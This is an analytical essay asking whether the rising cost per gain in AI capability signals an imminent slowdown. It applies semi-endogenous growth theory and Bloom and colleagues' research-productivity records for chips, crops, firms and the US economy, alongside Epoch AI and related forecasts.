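# Does Rising Spending per Capability Gain Signal an Imminent AI Slowdown?

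## What rising cost per gain and a slowdown mean

Progress in artificial intelligence costs more every year. Companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, improve them largely by using more compute, the computing work needed to train models, run them for users and test new ideas. According to Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, even though a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year.

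The results of that spending have grown at a steadier pace. Researchers measure them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Given how fast training spending has grown, a point on the index costs roughly 3.5 times as much in training as it did a year earlier, and twelve times as much as two years earlier. This estimate is crude because it leaves out research experiments and salaries, but it is clear enough that the cost per point is rising.

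Many observers conclude that progress must soon slow because costs cannot keep multiplying like this for long. Whether that follows depends on what "cost", "slow" and "soon" mean, and people use all three loosely.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) makes the most careful case that rising costs could slow AI progress. Maintaining the present rate of improvement takes ever larger investments. The biggest training runs already cost about $500 million in compute, and projections for the next generation range from $1 billion to $10 billion. The return is uncertain because consumers on average still have little trust in AI systems and many businesses struggle to use them. If revenue disappoints, companies may cut their investment sharply. Growth in training compute would then fall well below fivefold a year, and further gains would depend more on algorithmic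 progress, meaning methods that reach the same capability with less compute.

In this version, high costs slow progress only when funders stop paying, and some have begun to hesitate. *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) cites a November 2026 Bank of America survey in which a record net 38% of fund managers (those who agreed minus those who held the opposite view) said companies were overinvesting in AI. About 52% thought that one or more of the biggest builders of AI infrastructure would say within half a year that they were cutting spending. A month earlier, *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking* (Mills, 2026) described banks pulling back from AI debt. Fund managers' opinions are poor evidence of what the technology can do, but better evidence of whether funding will continue.

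### Three different costs

Talk of "the rising cost of AI" mixes up three quantities. Cost per gain is the spending needed for one more unit of progress in the best systems anyone has built. The price of an existing capability is what a user pays for work at a level some system has already reached. Total spending is everything the industry spends, including on the data centers and chips that serve customers.

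A small invented example shows how far these can drift apart. Suppose a developer's best model gains ten points on some index every year.

| Year | Index score | Spending to gain the ten points | Price of one job that needs a score of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 to 60 | $100 million | $10 |
| 2 | 60 to 70 | $300 million | $2 |
| 3 | 70 to 80 | $900 million | $0.40 |

Each year for three years, the developer's cost per gain triples, while the price customers pay for the old capability falls by four-fifths. Progress has not slowed, because the model still gains ten points each year.

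If the developer freezes its budget at $900 million a year, the next ten points cost $2.7 billion and take three years. The ten after that cost $8.1 billion and take nine. Progress drops from ten points a year to about three, and then to about one, even though the developer never cuts its spending.

Total spending can change independently of cost per gain. If a wave of new customers arrives in year 3, the industry builds data centers to serve them, and the total jumps even if nobody trains a better model that year. Headline figures for capital expenditure are a poor measure of cost per gain, partly because the same chips train models and answer users' questions.

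Real prices have moved much as in the table. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the prices that providers charged between April 2024 and November 2025 for tokens, the fragments of text by which they bill. It multiplies each price by the number of tokens a model used to complete a benchmark. For models with equal scores, the resulting bill fell about five- to tenfold a year. The bill for running frontier models rose three- to eighteenfold a year over the same period, because those models were larger and produced much longer chains of reasoning. The estimate for software tasks is imprecise because it rests on only 21 prices. The frontier figure excludes the cost of developing a better model.

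Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives one example of the falling price. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, scoring about 27% took some 43 million output tokens in April 2025. By December it took about 5 million and cost roughly a third as much. Epoch AI also says the price decline might slow, because models below a certain size may be too small for strong general work, and small models trained to imitate bigger ones seem to be more brittle.

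Cost per gain can also rise for reasons unrelated to how hard the gains are to achieve. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, from July 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin noted that the rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen 50% since December, after a decade in which a given amount of compute had become about 30% cheaper each year. He attributed the increase to demand for AI growing even faster than the supply of chips. A developer who pays that rent faces a higher cost per gain because AI is selling well.

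### Slowdown, stagnation and "imminent"

A slowdown is a fall in the rate of progress on a stated scale, while stagnation is progress at or near zero for years. Bengio and colleagues, using scenarios from the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), illustrate the difference with two older technologies. Antibiotic discovery slowed after its golden era of the 1940s to 1960s. The speed of passenger aircraft climbed until about 1960 and levelled off near 500 knots.

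A claim of a slowdown has to state its scale, because the same events can look different on different scales. The evaluator METR, for example, tracks AI agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in the working time of a human professional, that an agent completes at a given success rate. The time horizon has grown exponentially, so its rate of progress is measured as a doubling time, which Wiblin puts at seven months until the middle of 2024 and four months since. If an agent's horizon now went from 16 hours to 24 in four months, it would have gained a full working day, but progress measured by doubling time would still have slowed, because the old pace would have taken the horizon to 32 hours.

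The period chosen for comparison also matters. In 2026, Anthropic's unusually large model Claude Mythos Preview delivered about six months' worth of progress in three months, on the company's own variant of the ECI. Over the next two months, the pace returned to normal. Comparing only those two periods would have suggested a slowdown, even though the longer trend had not changed. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* uses current trends as a more reliable baseline, and sorts futures by whether the rate of progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or sharply accelerated.

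A slowdown can reasonably be called imminent if it begins within two years, which from late 2026 means before the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center takes about 2.1 years to build. Much of the computing capacity that will be in use in 2028 is therefore under construction or about to be, and a company that trimmed its building plans in 2027 would feel most of the effect after 2028. A slowdown within the two years would more likely come from additional compute no longer improving capability, or from a financial shock severe enough to halt projects halfway.

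Several well-argued forecasts place a slowdown outside that window, so they don't show that one is imminent. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) forecasts that electricity will begin to limit the growth of training runs around 2030. Wiblin expects a slowdown at about the same time because the AI industry will by then be taking a huge share of all the chips and memory that factories produce, and will no longer be able to grow by drawing them away from phones, games and ordinary computers.

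### Three readings of rising cost

On one interpretation, rising cost per gain is a sign of a coming slowdown. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so when each further gain costs more, the easy ones are running out. If that is right, gains should shrink even while spending keeps growing at its old pace.

Another reading is that rising cost is normal and doesn't indicate when a slowdown will come. Problems get harder in nearly every field, and better tools make up the difference. Wiblin cites an AI researcher's remark that some jobs that took a year of doctoral work a decade ago would now take an afternoon, largely because of shared code. All that extra productivity has kept progress roughly constant. This is one anecdote, but the reading can be tested. If it is right, cost per gain should have risen about as much in fields that kept thriving as in fields that stalled.

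The remaining reading is that rising cost shows how much progress depends on continued growth in spending. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work this out for AI agents. In their model the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by an algorithmic factor, which stands for how much each unit of compute achieves. Researchers raise that factor by running experiments, which also take compute, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. After a short adjustment, the growth rates fall into line:

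growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

Here c is a constant that reflects how strongly the horizon responds to training compute and how quickly better algorithms become harder to find. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast, so a horizon that doubled every seven months would double every fourteen. In this model, progress stays steady as long as compute grows steadily, even though better algorithms become harder to find.

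Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members share their training methods but differ in compute. Each tenfold increase in compute lengthened the time horizon by a roughly constant factor. The fit was good, though the trend flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers do not call two families decisive. They then made a forecast using OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, agents can complete month-long tasks half the time by 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The forecast assumes a seven-month doubling time, and the recent pace has been faster, but a change in compute growth would stretch a faster trend in the same proportion.

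Much depends on what happens to algorithmic progress when compute stops growing. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year (the range is twofold to sixfold). Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, this increases effective compute about fifteenfold a year. If compute stood still and methods kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow threefold a year. Progress that follows the logarithm of effective compute would then run at about 40% of its former speed, a marked slowdown but far from stagnation. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, better methods come from experiments that need compute, so the growth rate drifts towards zero when compute is frozen. The OECD lists this dependence as an open question.

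Some of these readings are compatible. Rising cost per gain can show that slower spending growth would hurt progress without indicating when a slowdown will come. The real disagreement is over whether gains will fade while spending keeps growing or hold up until that growth stops.

### What a useful warning sign must do

A reliable warning sign appears before progress stalls and not at other times. It can fail by giving a false alarm, when it appears but progress continues, or by missing a stall that happens without it.

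Suppose cost per gain rose in all ten technologies in a sample, and four of them stalled within a decade. Rising cost would have preceded every stall, but it would also have produced six false alarms. Knowing that cost had risen would leave the estimated chance of a stall at four in ten, the same as without that knowledge. If cost had instead risen in the four that stalled and in only one of the other six, the chance of a stall given rising cost would be four in five, and investors would have good reason to watch it. A list of stalled technologies whose cost per gain had risen therefore proves little until someone also counts the technologies where it rose and no stall followed.

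Predictions of an AI slowdown have also been wrong before. Wiblin recalls that between 2022 and 2025 people kept predicting that AI was about to hit a wall. Training costs rose throughout that period, but the rate of progress on the ECI stayed roughly constant until 2024 and then became two to three times faster. This record covers one technology over a few years, which is too short to show that the next prediction will also be wrong.

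A sign of an imminent slowdown also has to appear shortly before it. A sign that appears forty years before a stall is accurate but doesn't help anyone decide what to expect by 2028. If cost per gain nearly always rises, a more promising sign is a change in how fast it rises, say from threefold a year to tenfold, while spending is still growing at its usual rate.

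## What growth theory predicts when each advance costs more

Economists have worked on a general version of this problem since the 1990s, asking what happens to growth when each improvement takes more research than the last. They begin from an identity, which is true by definition:

growth rate of a technology = research productivity × research effort

Research effort is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. Research productivity is growth per unit of research effort. If 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 10% a year, and a decade later it takes 2,000 to achieve the same rate of improvement, research productivity has halved and cost per gain has doubled.

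Cost per gain is the inverse of research productivity, which limits its use as a warning. Progress slows only when cost per gain rises faster than spending, so the measure detects a slowdown only after it has begun. Forecasting a slowdown requires a theory of how research productivity changes as a technology improves.

### From constant effort to growing effort

In the first growth models built on research, which Paul Romer and others published around 1990, research productivity never changes. The growth rate is g = αS, where S is research effort and α is a constant. A fixed number of researchers then produces steady exponential growth forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) point out in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that a permanent research subsidy would permanently raise growth in such a model. Anyone who assumes constant research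 productivity will take a decline in it as a sign that something has gone wrong.

The assumption is fragile. Groth (2016), in *Robustness issues and scale effects*, calls it a knife-edge case because if research gets even slightly easier as knowledge accumulates, output becomes infinite in finite time, and if it gets slightly harder, growth with a constant population slows toward zero. The assumption also fits history badly, since it implies that growth rates should have climbed steadily as populations and the number of researchers grew through the twentieth century. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialized economies contradicts this and proposed a modified model. In the resulting theory, which economists call semi-endogenous growth, steady exponential progress needs research effort that itself grows exponentially.

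In the notation Bloom and colleagues use, the growth rate becomes

g = αS / A^β

where A is the level of the technology and β is the diminishing-returns parameter, which sets how quickly research productivity falls as the technology improves. With β = 0, this is the older model again. With β = 1, doubling the technology level halves research productivity, and with β = 2 the same doubling cuts it to a quarter. One reason for a positive β is that researchers pick the easy improvements first. Another, which Benjamin Jones documented in 2009, is that inventors have to learn more before they reach the frontier, so they file their first patents later in life and work in larger teams.

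The condition for steady growth takes three steps to derive. If g is constant, then S / A^β must be constant too, because α never changes. So S must grow exactly as fast as A^β. And when A grows at rate g, A^β grows at rate β × g. The growth rate of effort therefore equals βg, or, turned round,

g = (growth rate of S) / β

If effort grows 10% a year and β is 2, the technology improves 5% a year indefinitely. Research productivity, α / A^β, falls 10% a year, exactly offsetting the growth in effort. In this model, research productivity falls even when progress is steady.

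How fast research productivity falls is a poor guide to how hard a field is. In computer chips it has dropped about 6.8% a year since the early 1970s, faster than in the US economy as a whole, yet Bloom and colleagues estimate that chips have the lowest β of any technology they studied, about 0.2. They attribute the fast drop to demand for better chips, which led companies to expand research unusually quickly and so reach harder problems sooner. A steep rise in cost per gain can thus reflect rapidly growing spending on a fairly tractable problem. AI fits the steady pattern so far, since the cost of a point on Epoch AI's index has risen about as fast as training spending.

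The two theories also differ on what a one-off increase in spending achieves. In the older model, doubling effort permanently doubles the growth rate. Jones (1998) explains in *Growth* that in the semi-endogenous model, a bigger share of people in research raises the long-run level of income but not its long-run growth rate. Growth speeds up at first, but further advances become harder sooner, and the growth rate falls back to where it was. An observer who began measuring during the burst would see a slowdown, though the field had only returned to its usual growth rate at a higher level.

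### When effort stops growing

Now hold S fixed. In g = αS / A^β, only A still changes. As A grows at rate g, the denominator grows at rate βg, so the growth rate itself shrinks at rate βg. In symbols, dg/dt = −βg². Dividing both sides by −g² shows that 1/g rises by β every year. Starting from an initial growth rate g0, this gives

g(t) = g0 / (1 + βg0·t)

The denominator keeps getting larger, so the growth rate falls towards zero without ever reaching it. Most of the slowdown happens early, because a technology uses up its easier improvements faster when it is improving faster.

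Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, studied this path because other economists had dismissed it. Alwyn Young, for example, had concluded that without enough help from past discoveries, development "grinds to a halt". Groth and colleagues showed that the technology level instead follows A0 × (1 + βg0·t)^(1/β), which rises without limit. This path is a straight line if β is 1, curves upward more slowly than an exponential if β is smaller, and rises at a slowing pace if β is larger.

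The growth rate halves when βg0·t reaches 1. In a field that has been progressing steadily, βg0 equals the old growth rate of effort, so the halving time is one divided by that rate, whatever the value of β. Chip research effort grew about 6.8% a year, which gives a halving time of roughly 15 years. For AI, fourfold annual growth is a reasonable round figure for compute, between Epoch AI's growth rates for training costs and training compute. That is a continuous rate of about 139%, which gives a halving time of about nine months.

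| Growth rate, as a share of its old value | Time on flat effort, after growth of 6.8% a year | Time on flat effort, after fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 15 years | 9 months |
| One third | 29 years | 17 months |
| One quarter | 44 years | 26 months |
| One tenth | 132 years | 6.5 years |

The gap between the columns comes entirely from how fast effort had been growing before the freeze. Until then, rising effort offsets a fall in research productivity of 6.8% a year in chips and, on these assumptions, three-quarters a year in AI. Once effort stops rising, nothing offsets the fall. Fields whose inputs have grown quickly are therefore more exposed to a halt in spending growth than fields whose inputs have grown slowly, whatever their β.

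The nine-month figure covers only algorithmic progress. AI systems also improve because developers train them with more compute, and that contribution would end immediately if compute stopped growing. On the estimates that Bengio and colleagues cite, effective compute would then grow at about 40% of its old rate, falling to about 20% within nine months as the rate of algorithmic progress halved.

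The figure also depends on the field having been in a steady state before the freeze. If AI research effort has recently sped up and algorithmic progress has not yet caught up, the halving would take longer than nine months. It would take less time if progress was already faster than the growth of effort could sustain.

Treating compute as the whole of research effort probably exaggerates the danger, because research also depends on researchers, and companies can't quadruple their skilled staff every year. Ignoring duplicated work has the same effect. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) raises research effort to a power λ to allow for people working on the same idea at once, so doubling the number of researchers can produce less than twice the results. If λ were one half, both halving times would double, to about 29 years for chips and 17 months for AI.

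If a company froze its budget, its compute would still grow by about half each year, based on Epoch AI's figure for chip performance per dollar. Algorithmic progress would then settle at a little under 30% of its old rate for as long as chips kept getting cheaper at that pace.

A milder and more likely event is that effort keeps growing, but more slowly. If the growth rate of effort halves, the technology's steady growth rate also halves, and Jones gives a formula for how long the adjustment takes. If effort growth for chips fell from 6.8% to 3.4% a year, half the adjustment would take about 12 years. If AI effort went from quadrupling each year to doubling, half the adjustment would take about seven months.

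In the model, progress never quite stops, but only if someone keeps paying for research. Groth and colleagues also consider a constant population whose decision-makers value the future less than the present. Each discovery then adds less than the one before, until research is no longer worth doing. Everyone moves into ordinary production, and the economy stagnates completely. In their constant-population model, growth continues without limit, though at an ever lower rate, only when the planner gives future generations the same weight as the present one. Private investors want their money back within years, so they don't weigh the future this way.

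### Rising inputs as the null hypothesis

In the semi-endogenous model, rising cost per gain is normal for a field whose funding is still growing. Scott Alexander (2018), in *Is Science Slowing Down?*, went further, arguing that constant progress from exponentially rising inputs should be the null hypothesis and that it is almost inconceivable things could be otherwise. Bloom and colleagues had shown that doubling chip density took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and many people at a conference on the paper saw this as a failing that better institutions could fix.

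In most of his examples, Alexander asks what the world would look like if progress rose in proportion to the number of researchers. US economic growth was about 2% in 1930, and the number of researchers has since risen about 25-fold, so growth would now be 50% a year. Someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned some $50 million in 2018. Life expectancy at 65 was rising about two years per decade in 1930. If that rate had kept pace with biomedical research, it would have reached ten years per decade by about 1955, and nobody would have died of old age since. Psychology began with perhaps ten people and now has about 100,000 experimental psychologists, who aren't each producing insights that would earn a page in an introductory textbook.

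He extended the argument to the arts and sport. Shakespeare's England had about 1% of the population of today's English-speaking world, yet nobody can name a hundred living writers of his stature. The world had two local marathons in 1900 and has more than 800 now, but marathon records have improved at a steady or falling rate.

Several explanations for the pattern came up at the conference. One was that only a few geniuses make progress, so adding ordinary researchers achieves nothing. Another was that universities have become worse places to do research. Alexander rejected both as insufficient, because a larger population should contain more geniuses, and because worse universities alone cannot explain a pattern that runs from ancient Athens to modern athletics. He preferred the explanation that people made the easy discoveries first. For example, one man found phosphorus in 1669 by examining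 urine, while element 117 required a rare isotope from a single facility in Tennessee, accelerators in Russia and a worldwide team of theorists.

The economic and medical examples are good arguments against the older model because they show that growth rates don't scale with the number of researchers. But they don't show that inputs have to rise *exponentially*, rather than just a lot, to keep progress constant. The measured records of chips and crops are better evidence for that. The cultural examples are weaker still. One reader of the essay suggested that thousands of living writers may be as good as the early Shakespeare, but that an audience has room for only a few superstars however many people write. Marathon times are limited by the human body, which is unlike a shortage of ideas.

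Acquisition Talk's *Is science slowing down?* disagrees, arguing that several of the rejected explanations operate at once. Counting researchers overstates research effort if most of them pursue the same few ideas, which bureaucratic funding encourages. New approaches can also restart progress that had become expensive. In the Spanish-American War, naval gunners hit their targets with very few of their many thousands of shots. A few years later, crews who kept their guns continuously on target were at least a thousand times as effective. The navy's culture had been a bigger obstacle to this method than the cost of inventing it.

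Young, Peretto and other growth economists built a similar idea into models in which research can create new products as well as improve old ones. If the number of products grows in step with the population, research effort per product and the growth rate both stay constant. Jones showed that this result also requires parameters to take exact values. Bloom and colleagues used data for the whole US economy to test the extreme case, in which all growth comes from new products. Research productivity still fell sharply, so new lines of work had not made up for the rising difficulty of the old ones.

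Alexander's default still holds as a rule of thumb despite these objections, but only for fields whose inputs are still rising. It implies that rising cost per gain, by itself, should barely change anyone's estimate of whether AI is about to slow.

### Percentages or absolute amounts

How far research productivity has fallen depends on the units used to measure it. Bloom and colleagues compare a technology's yearly percentage growth with the number of researchers. Many people at the conference asked why they made this comparison. The number of transistors on a chip and the number of researchers both rose exponentially, so a graph of the two shows no obvious problem.

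According to Alexander, Michael Webb, a co-author of the paper, defended counting discoveries per researcher in percentages on the grounds that discoveries themselves produce percentage gains. For example, a new material that shrinks transistors by 5% along one dimension lets designers fit about 5% more on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million.

The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, took the opposite view. By his count, chips had gone through 25 doublings since the early 1970s and were about 32 million times as dense. The draft he was reading said the number of researchers had grown 25-fold, and he found it odd that this increase should surprise anyone. The next doubling would add about 32 million times as many transistors to each chip as the first one did. By that measure, each researcher would be more than a million times as productive. A later note, Equitable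 Growth's *Should-Read*, objects that ideas get harder to find only in a specification that relates percentage growth to a plain headcount of researchers, and that nobody has explained why this should be the benchmark.

Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point. They call it convenient to define an idea as a proportional improvement, and they say a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

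Multiplying both sides of g = αS / A^β by A gives the absolute improvement per year, αS × A^(1−β). If β is below 1, as it is for chips, each researcher's absolute contribution rises as the technology improves, while the percentage contribution falls. DeLong and Webb are then both describing the same data correctly, in different units. If β is above 1, both contributions fall. Jones puts β for the US economy at about 3, so even absolute improvements are getting harder there. DeLong's objection therefore has force for chips but much less for the economy as a whole.

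The same choice decides whether a freeze would count as a slowdown. If β = 0.2 and effort stayed flat for 15 years, the percentage growth rate of chip density would halve. Density would still rise about 32-fold, and the number of transistors added to a chip each year would be about 16 times as large as at the start. A manufacturer used to density doubling every two years would call that a slowdown, even though more transistors were being added each year than ever before.

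For AI, the natural unit depends on the measure. Algorithmic progress fits Webb's reasoning well, because a method that halves the compute for a training run does so for both large and small runs. The right unit is less clear for the time horizon of AI agents. Suppose developers pay $100 million to take the horizon from one hour to two, and $200 million to take it from two hours to four. The cost of a doubling has doubled, but each added hour still costs $100 million. Progress has become more expensive if customers value doublings, but not if they value added hours.

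The trend depends on how ideas are measured, and it reverses when the measure is patents. A study of 45 years of patenting by US firms, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), found that patents per unit of research input were rising on average. It also found that firms' growth in patents kept a fairly steady relationship with their growth in labor productivity. Patents are a looser measure of technical progress than transistor density, since firms can file more of them without inventing more. Some measures have a maximum, which makes a constant percentage gain impossible to sustain. Once nearly every naval shell hits its target, accuracy can't improve another thousandfold, and neither can an AI system's score on a benchmark where it already gets 95%.

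Some critics dispute that exponential growth is normal. The Edge Markets' *Economics might be very wrong about growth* describes a study of income per person in 18 mature economies from 1960 to 2013. A straight line fitted the data better than an exponential curve in 16 of them, and the exponential fitted only slightly better in the other two. If linear growth is the norm, percentage growth falls even in healthy economies, and a forecaster who expects a constant percentage will keep finding slowdowns. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable agreement among economists about the data, but the conclusion about constant effort depends on progress being "measured in a particular way".

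### Inputs cannot grow forever

At the conference, someone objected to Alexander's default that if progress needs exponentially more researchers, eventually everyone will be a researcher, and the number can then grow no faster than the population. He replied that common sense has a poor record when it contradicts long trends. A futurist in 1970 would have laughed at the idea of a million transistors on a chip, but the trend went far past that number. He conceded that some trends break and that Moore's law seemed to be slowing.

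Holden Karnofsky's *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find* (Cold Takes) agrees with Alexander that ideas naturally get harder to find and that culture is not to blame. But Karnofsky concludes that people should expect further stagnation in scientific output by default, unless something such as population growth increases research effort. The two writers differ over whether inputs will keep rising. Karnofsky's reasoning is closer to the model, in which an unbroken trend in A requires an unbroken trend in S. Alexander's examples show that people tend to predict the end of a trend too early, but they don't show where more researchers would come from.

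US history suggests that a long trend can depend on temporary factors. Jones calculates that population growth explains only about 20% of US economic growth since 1950. The rest came from rising education, a better allocation of workers to jobs and a larger share of people doing research. None of these improvements can continue indefinitely, so he warns that growth at the frontier could slow markedly. He adds that AI might one day replace human researchers and counteract the slowdown. AI developers have relied on a similar one-time shift, as their industry has drawn a growing share of the world's chips and investment.

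The model doesn't determine when such a shift ends, because it takes the growth of S as given. For a whole economy, the long-run limit on that growth is population, but for AI it is the supply of chips, electricity and money, which growth theory leaves out.

It cannot supply the value of β for AI either, and data on recent progress constrain β only loosely. If research effort grows fourfold a year and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result between twofold and sixfold a year, the range Bengio and colleagues cite, then g = (growth rate of S) / β puts β between about 0.8 and 2. At the low end, each unit of effort yields a larger absolute gain as methods improve, while at the high end it yields a smaller one. If research effort were frozen, methods would improve about 2.4-fold by the time their growth rate had halved if β were 0.8, but only about 1.4-fold if it were 2.

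β may not even be constant. For two kinds of cancer research, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, and they suggest that in some areas ideas get easier to find at first. A young field could be in that early phase, in which case its recent record would make the later decline look gentler than it will be.

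## Records from chips, crops and the whole economy

Estimating β for a technology requires decades of data on how fast it improved and how much research went into it. Bloom and colleagues assembled this data for computer chips, four crops, several areas of medicine, more than a thousand listed companies and the US economy as a whole. The final version of their paper appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, and most later arguments about whether ideas are getting harder to find start from its numbers.

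### How they counted effort and progress

In every field, they measured effort as research spending divided by the earnings of highly educated workers. They measured progress by transistor density for chips, yield per acre for crops, and total factor productivity for the whole economy. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that extra labor and capital cannot explain.

Chip density grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, nearly doubling every two years. The research effort behind it rose 18-fold, so research productivity halved roughly every ten years.

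The crop records cover corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat from 1969 to 2009. Yields grew by about 1.5% a year on average, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Bloom and colleagues measured this effort both with research on better seeds alone and with crop protection research added. Research productivity fell on both measures for corn, soybeans and wheat. For cotton, it fell on the seed-only measure but rose by 1.3% a year on the broader one.

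In the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth has gradually fallen. Bloom and colleagues calculate that research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Rising effort accounts for a factor of 23, and slower growth for less than a factor of two. The spending data include software, books, music and films as well as laboratory research, but leave out research done abroad. The decline was interrupted in the 1990s, when productivity growth recovered by more than effort increased and research productivity rose slightly.

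The company data are weaker because Bloom and colleagues used growth in sales, stock market value or employment as a stand-in for new ideas, and all of these can change for reasons unrelated to research. They also left out decades in which a company shrank. Among 469 companies they could follow for three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity, measured by sales, fell 9.2-fold. Research productivity rose at a minority of companies and stayed roughly constant at fewer than one in twenty.

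The table gives estimates from the 2017 working paper. Each range for a crop covers the two ways of counting research.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | about −5% | more than 3 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
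| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Listed US companies, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

The medical records have no β because their measures of progress, such as years of life saved, do not grow exponentially.

### Why chips became expensive so fast

In these records, β is the rate at which research productivity fell divided by the rate at which the technology improved. It is about 0.2 for chips (about 7% divided by 35%) and more than 3 for the whole economy (about 5% divided by 1.5%). To keep growing at the same rate, the chip industry needed only about 15% more research effort each time chip density doubled, while the economy needs about ten times as much each time its productivity doubles. Chip density doubled more than 20 times in those 43 years, and an extra 15% each time compounds to roughly the 18-fold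 rise in research effort that Bloom and colleagues measured.

Chip research became expensive quickly because chips improved quickly. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year in chips and 7.3% in soybeans, counting only seed research for soybeans, but chip density grew more than 20 times as fast as crop yields. Bloom and colleagues attribute the heavy spending on chip research to the usefulness of better chips in nearly every industry.

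If chip companies had increased their research effort by 4.3% a year, as the whole economy did, then with β at 0.2, density growth would have settled at about 21% a year. Density would have doubled about every three years instead of every two, and research productivity would have fallen by only 4.3% a year. An observer watching for alarming rises in cost would have worried less about this industry than about the real one, even though its progress was slower.

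Research productivity fell much faster in China than in Germany or the United States. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, repeated the company-level analysis with three decades of data from Germany and China. Their later essay, *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?* (Böing and Hünermund, 2023), reports that research productivity fell by 5.2% a year in Germany, halving in 13 years, much as in the United States. In China it fell by 23.8% a year, halving in three years.

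Research productivity fell much faster in China than in Germany mostly because Chinese companies raised their research spending faster, by 21.9% a year against about 3.3%. Subtracting the growth in spending from the fall in research productivity gives the decline in the growth rate of output, which was about 1.9% a year in both countries. At that pace, a company that began by growing 3% a year would be growing about 1.7% a year three decades later. Company data are a noisy measure of technology in these countries too, but the pattern matches the one in chips.

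### Chips since 2014

The chip record that Bloom and colleagues compiled ends in 2014, but Nvidia's published specifications allow a rough continuation. Its GM204 graphics chip from 2014 had 5.2 billion transistors on 398 square millimeters, or about 13 million per square millimeter. The H100, from 2022, has 80 billion on 814 square millimeters, or about 98 million per square millimeter. Density therefore rose about 7.5-fold in seven and a half years. That is about 27% a year on the scale that puts Moore's law at 35%, and the doubling time lengthened from two years to about 2.6. The comparison probably overstates the recent growth, because the 2014 chip was made with a process that was already several years old.

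This is a slowdown but nowhere near stagnation. Designers have also worked around it by joining pieces of silicon. Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell processor combines two large pieces to reach 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as the H100. The number of transistors per processor has therefore kept growing fast, much faster than the number per square millimeter.

Research budgets rose over the same years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, spent about $1.9 billion on research and development in 2014 and $6.4 billion in 2024. Intel's budget rose from $11.5 billion to $16.5 billion, and that of ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits, rose from about €1.1 billion to €4.3 billion. Together the three budgets nearly doubled, growing about 6% a year before adjusting for higher wages. Up to 2014, research effort across the industry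 had grown 6.8% a year after that adjustment.

If the three companies are typical, research effort and chip density both grew more slowly after 2014, as the semi-endogenous model predicts. But three companies are a small sample compared with the dozens that Bloom and colleagues counted, and some of the slowdown in density may come from physical limits that would have applied regardless of spending.

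### Patents and the case against scarcer ideas

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) present the sharpest challenge to Bloom and colleagues in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They point out that Bloom and colleagues never observed ideas directly, but compared research spending with growth and inferred that ideas had become scarcer. That inference is valid only if ideas turn into growth at a constant rate.

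Fort and colleagues separately examined the link between research and patents and the link between patents and growth. They matched US patents to census records covering nearly all private employers from 1977 to 2021. To allow for differences in patent quality, they also counted citations by other companies and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

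Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Breakthroughs per dollar surged during the computer and internet boom, then fell back, but finished above where they began. Individual companies also got more from increasing their budgets, with 10% more research spending associated with about 2.5% more patents around 1980 and about 4.6% more in the 2010s. The choice of deflator does not explain why these results differ from those of Bloom and colleagues. Fort and colleagues adjusted for consumer prices rather than wages, as Bloom and colleagues did, and consider their own choice more cautious. Skilled wages have risen faster than prices, so dividing by wages would have shown a smaller rise in research effort and a larger rise in patents per unit of effort.

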